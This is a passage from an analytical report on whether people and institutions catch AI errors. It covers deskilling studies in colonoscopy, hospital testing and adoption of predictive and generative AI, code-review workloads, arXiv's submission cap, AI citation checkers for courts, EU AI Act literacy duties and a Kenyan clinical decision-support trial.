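AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Their detection rate was higher afterwards (36.3%) than before, but their patients in that later period were older and differed in other ways. After adjustment for these differences, the rate was almost the same as before. So using AI had no lasting effect on their skill, although some of them did very few procedures in the last period. People who used AI in the programming trial did learn less, but they were learning a new tool, whereas the doctors were practising a skill they already had.

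The Polish decline equals a fall of about 27% in the odds of finding an adenoma. In Norway, the odds for experienced doctors fell by an estimated 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one would therefore be hard to reconcile with the Norwegian data, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth and the Polish estimate has its own margin of error.

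Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the procedures without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups.

A third study is some evidence against that explanation. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years while they did some procedures with AI and others without it, much as the Polish doctors did. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team reports no evidence that detection without AI got worse. However, doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. A temporary loss of skill is possible, but there is little reason so far to think that using AI for a few months does lasting damage to experienced doctors' skills.

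### How much difference expertise makes to uncaught errors

When the AI was wrong, the least experienced people were 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely to be wrong as the most experienced in three of the four image-reading experiments in the table above, and 2.1 times as likely in the fourth, on brain scans. Only the brain-scan ratio exceeds the 1.75 needed to outweigh the largest firms' greater use of AI in the Census figures.

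These numbers also change the earlier example of two firms, in which the large firm caught 90% of errors and the small one 30%. If they caught errors only as well as the most and least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment (45.5% and 19.8%), the large firm would have about 11 uncaught errors instead of two, and the small one about eight instead of seven. The small firm would still have more uncaught errors per AI task (4% against 2.7%), but the large firm would have more in total because it uses AI twice as much.

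These catch rates may not carry over to real work. The experimenters made the AI wrong in, for example, 30% of the main set of mammograms and 43% of the X-rays, far more often than a useful product would be. Frequent errors can make people more wary. Average trust in the X-ray model fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the experiment. Doctors who rarely see an error may catch a smaller share of them. But doctors at work can order another test or ask a colleague, which most participants could not do.

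Most of the experiments also used simulated AI or older models. Experts may miss more of a newer model's errors if it tends to get the same cases wrong as they do, because an expert who makes the same mistake as the AI sees no disagreement and has no reason to look again. Newer systems can also give reasons and sources for a wrong answer, which the experiments with made-up AI diagnoses did not test.

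The gap could be much larger between professionals and the public. Even the least experienced participants in these experiments were medical students, student radiographers or junior doctors. A patient who asks a chatbot about a scan usually can't read the scan, so they can't check the answer against their own judgement.

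## Whether hospitals that test their AI adopt it later

In 2024, American hospitals that tested their existing AI most thoroughly were slower to start using generative AI than hospitals that did some testing, but faster than those that did little or none. This finding comes from the American Hospital Association (AHA)'s yearly technology survey, which records whether hospitals use AI and whether they have tested it on their own patients. Surveys of businesses and law firms rarely record both for the same organisation.

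### Why a model can fail in a new hospital

Much hospital AI is predictive, scoring each patient's risk of, say, a fall or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The model may have been trained on the records of patients quite unlike those at the hospital that buys it. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm trained on patients in Boston, which may not work elsewhere.

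Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who go on to develop sepsis and 10% of those who don't. In a city hospital where 10% of patients develop it, 47% of the alarms are right. In a rural hospital where only 1% do, 7% are right, and nurses may start to ignore the alarms. The model may also become worse at distinguishing patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't, for example if it relies on blood results that arrive within an hour in one hospital and the next day in another.

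*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. In an outside evaluation, the model scored 0.63, far below its advertised performance. The score is the chance that the model rates a patient who develops sepsis as higher-risk than one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

Local evaluation means checking a model against the hospital's own data. The AHA survey lists three kinds: testing for accuracy, testing for bias (such as more false alarms for patients of one race than another) and monitoring the model once it is in use. To test accuracy, a hospital can run the model on past patients' records and compare its scores with what happened to those patients.

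Small hospitals have a harder time testing their AI, even when they are willing. If a model flags 16 of the 20 sepsis patients a small hospital treats in a year, its true detection rate there could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. At a large hospital where it flags 400 of 500, the range narrows to 76% to 83%. According to AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), many rural hospitals also lack the expertise and resources to adapt outside models.

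### Which hospitals use predictive AI and which test it

In a January 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey. They found that 65% used predictive models, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Testing was more common among hospitals with high profit margins, members of multi-hospital systems and hospitals that built their own models.

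Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models. This counts against the simple claim that AI use is highest where checking is weakest.

A study's explanations for why hospitals skip testing their AI include cost, a lack of technical skill and underestimating the harm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals that used models to predict risks to inpatients were more likely to report testing than those that used them for billing, perhaps because billing seems harmless.

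A 2025 brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, adds figures for 2024. In the table, a hospital counts as testing its AI if it had tested most or all of its models for accuracy. Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the share of all hospitals that used predictive AI without testing most of it.

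| | Used it, 2023 | Used it, 2024 | Users that tested, 2023 | Users that tested, 2024 | Used it mostly untested, 2023 | Used it mostly untested, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31% | 37% | 44% | 41% | 17% | 22% |
| Part of a system | 81% | 86% | 66% | 76% | 28% | 21% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% | 57% | 60% | 21% | 22% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% | 65% | 75% | 27% | 20% |
| Critical access | 46% | 50% | 59% | 59% | 19% | 21% |
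| Not critical access | 74% | 80% | 63% | 74% | 27% | 21% |

In 2023, the better-resourced hospitals in each pair were more likely to use mostly untested AI, because they used much more AI overall. A year later, the difference had disappeared. Hospitals in systems had started testing more of their models, while independent hospitals had increased their use of AI without testing more.

"Mostly untested" may be too harsh a label, because it includes hospitals that answered "don't know." Across all users in 2024, 71% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 11% had tested some or a few, and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that had tested none. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, so "don't know" isn't reassuring, but it doesn't prove that nobody ran a test.

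The figures may also overstate how many hospitals in health systems use models tested on their own patients. The question covers testing on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small rural hospital could answer yes because its owner had tested the model on patients in a city 200 miles away.

Rural hospitals' use of AI rose by 8 percentage points in the year and urban hospitals' by 4, while the gap in accuracy testing between them widened from 8 points to 15. This is consistent with AI spreading fastest where checking is weakest, but the difference in growth is small enough to be due to chance, and critical access hospitals, most of them presumably rural, show the opposite pattern, with use rising by 4 points compared with 6 at other hospitals.

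### Early and late adopters of generative AI

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, tested more directly whether hospitals' checking of their AI is linked to when they adopt it. They sorted 2,174 hospitals into three groups, using answers collected between April and September 2024. "Early adopters" (31.5%) already used generative AI built into their record system. "Fast followers" (24.7%) planned to start using it within a year. The other 43.7% planned to adopt it later, had no plans to, or didn't know.

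The table shows how these groups varied depending on how many kinds of local evaluation a hospital did on most or all of its predictive AI. It covers only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Kinds of evaluation | Share of these hospitals | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
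| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The hospitals in the first row were the furthest behind in adopting generative AI, except for those with no predictive AI, of which only 4.5% used generative AI. If weak checking went with early adoption, the first-row hospitals should have been ahead.

In the study, hospitals with all three kinds of evaluation were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be early adopters than those with one kind (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6 points), after adjustment for size, ownership, finances, record system and other traits.

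That comparison covers only the 1,302 hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year. It therefore compares hospitals using the technology with hospitals that said they would, and leaves out those with no such plan. The evaluation was also of predictive AI, not generative AI. A hospital that monitored its sepsis model closely might have started using a generative tool without testing it, and a hospital that did not monitor its sepsis model might have tested its generative tool first.

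The comparison also depends on the roughly one in ten hospitals with predictive AI that reported exactly one kind of evaluation, and it isn't obvious why these hospitals would be the most likely to adopt early. Everson and colleagues conclude that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters, but this doesn't hold for the third of hospitals that reported no evaluation.

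### Suppliers, chains and caution

Before adjustment, the gap between the same two groups was much larger, at 28 percentage points. Among hospitals that used or planned to use generative AI, 78% of those with one kind of evaluation had already started using it, compared with 50% of those with all three. The adjustments remove more than half of this gap, so most of it seems to come from other differences between the hospitals.

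The supplier of the record system is probably one of them. In 2024, 49% of hospitals with Epic's system used generative AI, compared with 16% with Oracle's and 14% with Meditech's. A hospital whose supplier offers an AI feature may only need to turn it on, while others have to wait or buy a separate product. Even after adjustment, hospitals that got predictive AI from their record supplier were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be early adopters than those that got it only from other sources, nearly twice the gap associated with testing.

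For-profit hospitals reported more testing than any other group in ONC's 2024 figures. Among them, 83% tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and the same share did so for bias. Only 6.5% used generative AI that year, but 51% planned to within a year. For-profit hospitals made up 14% of all hospitals and 28% of the fast followers.

The study adjusts for ownership but not for which chain a hospital belongs to. If one large chain tested its models centrally and scheduled generative AI for 2025, dozens of its hospitals would appear as careful late adopters because of a single decision. The article describes no correction for such shared decisions, so the confidence interval may be too narrow.

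Everson and colleagues suggest that some fast followers were more cautious and wanted better evidence before they started. That is plausible, since hospitals that insist on testing need time to do it. But the survey had no question about why hospitals waited, so we can't tell whether they were being cautious or waiting for a supplier to release its product.

The cost of hiring experts doesn't seem to have led poorer hospitals to adopt AI sooner, though it may draw individuals to chatbots. Among the same 1,302 hospitals, those in the top fifth for operating margins were 5.9 points more likely than the rest to have already started. Those with the highest share of patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, were 8.9 points less likely.

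### What happened in 2025

Generative AI then spread faster than hospitals had planned. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) covers the next survey, which 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. Use of generative AI built into the record system had risen from 31.5% to 61%. A year earlier, 56% of hospitals had either used it or planned to. When tools outside the record system are included, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, compared with 69% for predictive AI.

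The careful hospitals' delay may have been short. If every hospital had carried out its 2024 plans and no others had adopted generative AI, 80% of those with all three kinds of evaluation would have been using it within a year, compared with 79% of those with one kind and 48% of those with none. Thorough testing would then have delayed adoption by up to about a year without reducing how many hospitals eventually adopted. The 2025 results aren't broken down by testing, so we can't tell whether this happened.

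Hospitals with more resources were still ahead in AI adoption in 2025. After adjustment, members of multi-hospital systems were 16 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use generative AI, and hospitals with high margins were 11 percentage points more likely than the rest. System members also used AI for 1.6 more of the 16 purposes the survey listed.

Some gaps in adoption between hospitals may be smaller for generative AI than for predictive AI. Critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, a difference that could be chance. Richwine and colleagues think generative AI may reach a wider range of hospitals because it seems less risky and depends less on well-organised data.

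The most common use also helps explain this. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used AI to write notes from recordings of appointments. The doctor was in the room and can correct the note from memory, which is easier than judging a diagnosis. However, experiments show that doctors often accept wrong advice. Other uses give staff less opportunity to catch errors. For example, 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients, who may have no way of knowing when it is wrong.

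Generative AI tools are harder for a hospital to test than a sepsis score. A computer can compare thousands of scores with what happened to the patients, but a person has to read a generated note and compare it with what the doctor and patient said. On its 2025 survey form, AHA (2025) asks hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated on their own data. Richwine and colleagues don't report the answers, which would show whether hospitals that adopted quickly also tested less.

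### Speed without a higher level

The hospital data on levels of adoption contradict the original claim. Independent and rural hospitals test AI less and use it less, and the hospitals that tested their predictive AI least were also the least likely to use generative AI.

The evidence on speed gives the claim a little more support. Among hospitals that were ready to adopt AI, the most careful took longer to start, and hospitals that test less have increased their use of AI without catching up on testing. Everson and colleagues argue that hospitals' resources and the suppliers of their record systems may drive adoption more than their ability to test. If so, weak testing neither leads hospitals to adopt AI nor stops them.

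Public money could now speed up AI adoption in the places least able to test it. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that a $50 billion federal programme is set to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, despite little evidence that such tools improve health or access to care there. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the programme could also help rural hospitals build the capacity to assess AI. If it pays mainly for the tools, rural hospitals could catch up with urban ones in using AI but fall further behind in testing it.

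## Checks made by someone or something other than the user

A person who can't check AI output may still be protected if someone or something else checks it. A judge may look up a case that the litigant never read, or an automatic test may reject faulty code. Such checks help these people most when their work must be checked before anyone relies on it. Much AI-assisted work doesn't have to be, and where it does, reviewers have more and more to read.

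### Reviewers with twice as much to read

The best measurements of this load come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. By the end of the study, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

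People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. AI reviewers took on more of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

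He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not cluster in the days after an AI-written change. These measures miss undiscovered flaws, so they can't show that the AI reviewers caught as much as people would have.

Other evidence on reviewers' work is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests in public projects are still less likely than people's to get a review, but the gap has been shrinking, so review can apparently catch up in some places.

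Outside checks may take up experienced people's time. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the limited release of GitHub Copilot in 2021. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own code output fell by 19%. The contributors less able to catch errors did have their work checked, but the checking took time from the people best able to write the code.

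### What a reviewer can do when time runs short

Suppose a team has 60 hours a week for review and receives 120 pieces of work a week, so each piece gets 30 minutes. If the number of pieces doubles and the review hours stay the same, each piece gets 15 minutes. Suppose also that half of all pieces contain one error, and that a 30-minute review catches 60% of errors, while a 15-minute review still catches 40% because reviewers find the obvious errors first. The table uses these invented numbers to compare the team's options.

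| | Pieces let through | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before output doubles | 120 | 24 |
| Review all 240 for 15 minutes each | 240 | 72 |
| Review a random half properly and wave the rest through | 240 | 84 |
| Review the riskiest half properly and wave the rest through | 240 | 66 |
| Accept only 120 pieces | 120 | 24 |

Output doubles, but uncaught errors triple if the team skims everything. Concentrating on the riskiest half lets slightly fewer errors through, assuming that half contains three-quarters of them. But reviewers would have to identify the risky work before reading it, which is harder when AI makes careless work look polished.

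Many code reviewers say they have become more selective. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August 2026. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The strategies they found most helpful included making code authors do more of the checking before they request a review. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it leaves more of the checking to the AI user, who may be the person least able to do it.

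### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv chose roughly the option in the last row of the table. It is a website where scientists post papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. On 1 October 2026, it limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap in response to rising submissions, which went from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. If the moderators' total hours stayed the same, their time per paper roughly halved.

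The cap limits the number of papers submitted, regardless of how well anyone checked them. It doesn't affect an author who submits one careless paper a month, but a careful group that finishes three may have to wait. The group could avoid the limit by having different co-authors submit its papers, since the cap applies only to the person who submits. The astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this.

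Still, the cap may be better targeted than it seems. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time, rather than the amount of science being done, now determines how much enters the record each month.

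Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, and one month is too short a period to judge its effect.

arXiv has another rule that does concern checking. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or an instruction that the AI left in the text. Like the court records, this rule catches the clumsiest errors. A badly designed experiment with genuine references would pass.

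In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people to report security flaws, because AI-written reports were taking up their time and revealing few real problems.

### Work that never reaches a reviewer

Courts do more than most institutions to check AI output for people who are poorly placed to check it themselves. A self-represented litigant's filing goes to a judge and usually to an opponent, and either may look up the cases it cites. But this check mainly protects the court and the other side. The litigant may lose time, credibility or money when someone discovers that the AI invented a case. If neither side has a lawyer, the court's own staff may be the only people able to check.

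No judge checks AI advice that stops someone from going to court. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that they have no defence against an eviction, the tenant files nothing for a judge to read. A small business that puts its own AI-built website online also gets no outside check beforehand, so the first outsider to examine the code could be an attacker.

Even in court, filings are becoming harder to check. Newer AI models cite more cases per document than older ones did, and they cite more obscure cases, which take longer to look up. Litigants are also likely to file more as drafting gets easier.

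### Software that checks citations

Software could relieve judges and opponents of some of this work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI models find errors in legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs lawyers filed in federal appeals between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included nonexistent cases, real cases under the wrong name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what the court decided. The researchers also added 300 AI-written statements of what real cases had held, most of them wrong.

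Models that could search legal databases and the web did better than models that could not. With these tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer errors (63%), but 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Newer models have replaced both and may do better.

Invented cases were the easiest to find. All but the smallest model caught more than 80% of them, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's shorter account of the research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reports that GPT-5 caught every one. But GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often leave page numbers out.

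About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, a far higher share than a court would normally see. The table estimates the results for 1,000 citations, 50 of them wrong. The figures are rough because the estimate assumes that each flag concerns a different citation and that the models flag correct citations at the same rate as in the test.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 42 | 31 |
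| False alarms | about 380 | about 60 |
| Citations left for a person to look up | about 420 | about 90 |

Either model would save a law clerk a lot of reading. GPT-5 would leave the clerk fewer than half of the citations to look up and would miss eight errors. Opus 4.8 would leave fewer than a tenth but miss 19 errors. A court that worries most about invented law might prefer GPT-5, but one with no spare staff might only have time for the few lookups that Opus 4.8 leaves.

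Many false alarms involved correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, did not find. The test included 132 of these. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, flagged 66%. A person who searches only the free database could make the same mistake. Failing to find a case there is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that AI invented it. Lawyers can find out whether the case exists by searching a commercial database, which most self-represented litigants can't afford.

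Canada has less of this problem because its free database, CanLII, is nearly complete for recent decisions. A Canadian tribunal has observed that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that American courts can't reasonably expect the same of people without lawyers.

### Error rates of free models

The Princeton researchers also measured how often AI invents citations. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each once the default on the free plan. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers conclude that free and cheap models are probably not improving in legal work.

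People who can't afford a lawyer are more likely to use a free chatbot. If people who are worse at catching errors also use worse tools, they have more errors to catch. A litigant who used GPT-5.1 would have to catch 81% of its false citations to be left with as few as someone who used the best GPT-4o model and checked nothing.

The experiment excluded models available only to paying users, so it doesn't measure the gap between free and paid tools. It also stops at late 2025. Free models may have improved since then, which could help explain why Charlotin logged fewer new cases during 2026. Liu and colleagues write that filings with invented citations are growing steadily, but their chart shows a running total, which can't fall even if new filings become less frequent.

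A citation checker that people have to seek out will mostly reach those who already suspect a problem. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that courts screen filings when they arrive, and that AI companies build verification into their free products. Either measure would protect a litigant who has never heard that AI invents cases. Software can also keep up with the volume of filings far more easily than clerks can, though someone would still have to deal with the citations it flags.

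### AI reviewers and warning labels

In software, automatic review has not clearly reduced people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 project maintainers who began using an AI reviewer that GitHub introduced in February 2025 with others who had not yet done so or never did. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more comments on each.

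The quick feedback seems to have encouraged people to submit more. People's submissions surged in the first month and then fell back, but those from automated accounts kept rising. When the AI had reviewed changes, projects merged people's slightly faster and automated accounts' more slowly. Maintainers chose whether to use the tool, so some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. The tools may still help, since the most overloaded people may have been the first to try them.

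Software can also warn users instead of checking for them. In a 2026 randomised trial of 72 physicians who had AI advice on diagnoses, those who saw cues about the AI's accuracy and colour-coded ratings of its answers scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The gain is worthwhile, but the trial was small and tested the cues and ratings together, so it can't show which helped.

The result may not carry over to the public either. A doctor who sees a low rating can reconsider the diagnosis, while a patient may learn only that something could be wrong. To be useful, the ratings also have to be low when the AI is wrong, since a high rating on a wrong answer could do more harm than no rating.

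### What European law requires

From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that use AI in their work ("deployers") to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July 2026. Deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation describes the old duty as a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

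A short course could presumably satisfy the new wording but may do little to help people catch errors. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when an AI gave them wrong advice.

The EU AI Act is stricter about uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire. Deployers will have to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee these systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The rules now take effect in 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so there is no evidence yet on whether they improve checking.

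### Whether duties follow size, risk or the ability to check

Under the AI Act, the duty to provide competent oversight depends on the AI system's risk, while the company's size mostly affects paperwork. Smaller companies that develop high-risk AI can submit simpler technical documents and scale their quality systems to their size, but their products must be just as safe. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 and before the state postponed it, went further by excusing many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from running a risk-management programme and assessing the system's impact.

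There is a good reason to impose lighter requirements on small firms. If compliance costs €5,000 whatever a firm's size, that is €2,500 per worker in a firm of two and €20 per worker in a firm of 250. But exempting small firms removes the requirement to check from some of the organisations with the fewest people to do the checking.

Under the Act, a user's ability to check AI output has little effect on whether they owe a duty. A two-person firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot has to support its staff's AI literacy, but the high-risk rules don't cover that use. The Act doesn't apply at all to a tenant who uses the same chatbot for their own eviction case, because it excludes personal, non-professional use. Fining tenants for poor oversight would make little sense, and people in that position need help more than a duty. The amended Act offers some help to small businesses. It tells the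 European Commission and national governments to support them with AI literacy, and requires the Commission to publish practical examples.

### What courts require

A rule that predates AI requires anyone who signs a filing in US federal court, whether a lawyer or a person representing themselves, to vouch that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Some judges have added rules about AI. In 2023, a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted.

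A certificate can remind a lawyer to spend 20 minutes checking the citations, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know what a proper check involves or can't get into the database. Liu and colleagues conclude that sanctions and disclosure rules are not designed for self-represented litigants. They say the guidance courts give these litigants doesn't mention invented citations, and they want it to explain the risk and show people how to check.

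It is also unclear how well these rules work for lawyers. Several judges have raised penalties because they thought smaller ones had failed to deter anyone. Better AI models could explain the recent fall in new cases, and nobody seems to have compared courts that require certificates with similar courts that don't.

### Trained helpers and required verification

Markovic (2025), in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, proposes two reforms for American civil courts, one that provides help and one that imposes a duty. The first is to train "justice tech workers" to advise people without lawyers on using AI responsibly. Public money would pay for these workers, according to Texas A&M's *Without reforms, AI could deepen America’s justice gap, expert says*. They could direct people to legal tools vetted by non-profits and check filings for errors before they reach the court.

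This is the most direct attempt to bring an outside check to people who can't check for themselves, but it would have the same limits as other human review. A worker who spent half an hour on each filing could review 3,000 in a 1,500-hour year. An estimated 92% of Americans with civil legal problems get no formal legal help, so the programme would need many workers or a way to pick the riskiest filings. It would also miss people who never ask for help because they don't realise their problem is a legal one. Markovic regards this as perhaps the most basic barrier.

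The second reform would require reasonable verification of both facts and legal sources in the kinds of case where people often have no lawyer. Markovic is partly concerned about the landlords and debt collectors on the other side, who can use AI to bring more claims, including claims once too small to justify a lawyer's time. Requiring them to verify each claim, which they can afford to do, would catch errors and also slow the flow of cases, because their costs would rise with the number of claims.

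The same requirement would be harder on a tenant who has to verify an AI-written defence alone. Markovic acknowledges that checking every citation takes time and reduces the savings that AI is supposed to bring. A debt collector with thousands of claims can treat this checking as a routine part of business, but a tenant could end up filing no defence at all if none of the trained helpers is available.

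## Whether unchecked AI is better than the help people had before

Unchecked AI can be better than nothing, but it isn't always. At a group of Kenyan clinics, an AI tool that reviews clinicians' notes reduced their errors, even though it missed many errors and clinicians often ignored it. In another Kenyan experiment, AI advice seems to have left struggling business owners worse off than they would have been with almost no advice. In American federal courts, far more people now sue without a lawyer, but they win about as rarely as before, and other people bear part of the burden.

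### What people would have had instead

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A chatbot that is wrong 40% of the time is worse than a good lawyer, but these people often can't get one. Counting uncaught AI errors makes AI look worse than it is for them, because the count leaves out the mistakes they would have made alone, such as misreading an eviction notice, which nobody would have recorded.

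Suppose a right answer leaves someone better off by G than having no help, and a wrong answer leaves them worse off by L. If the AI is wrong with probability e and nobody checks it, using it pays on average when

(1 − e) × G > e × L

At an error rate of 40%, this holds as long as a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 10%, the limit rises to nine times.

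The size of L depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Two tenants may use the same chatbot and be equally unable to check its answers. If the first would otherwise have ignored the court papers, they would probably have lost by default, so a bad AI-written defence would do them little harm. The second may have an offer to stay in the flat and pay the arrears in instalments, and could lose their home if the chatbot wrongly tells them to reject it.

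Comparing AI with no help also doesn't fit everyone. Few AI users in the KFF poll on health advice named cost as a major reason for using it, so many could presumably have seen a provider. And AI could make the alternative worse if it leads to less public support for legal aid, as Simshaw fears in a two-tiered system.

### AI as the checker

The worry so far has been that people fail to check AI's work, but AI can also check theirs. When it does, any error it misses would have happened anyway. It does harm only when it talks someone out of a right decision or wastes their time. Even a mediocre checker can therefore help if people make many errors without it.

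Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, make many errors. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one clinical officer said her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to consult.

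*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda built into its record system. When a clinician finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes against a summary of clinical guidelines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can still overrule it.

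From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the share of visits with an error from March onward, after a one-month introductory period. The first two columns are calculated from the reported reductions.

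| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The tool missed many diagnostic errors. The physicians found one in about 20% of visits where its last reading of the diagnosis was green. But the tool prevented a diagnostic error in roughly one visit in 18, which is a real gain where a third of visits have one.

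Installing the tool was not enough to achieve this. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in over a third of visits, about as often as the comparison group, for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%.

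Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed roughly level for those who couldn't. This is the opposite of the skill loss that the Polish colonoscopy study suggested, though clinicians may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

That possibility matters for the main result too, because the physicians judged written notes and never saw the patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more could improve the notes more than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

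### Whether patients got better

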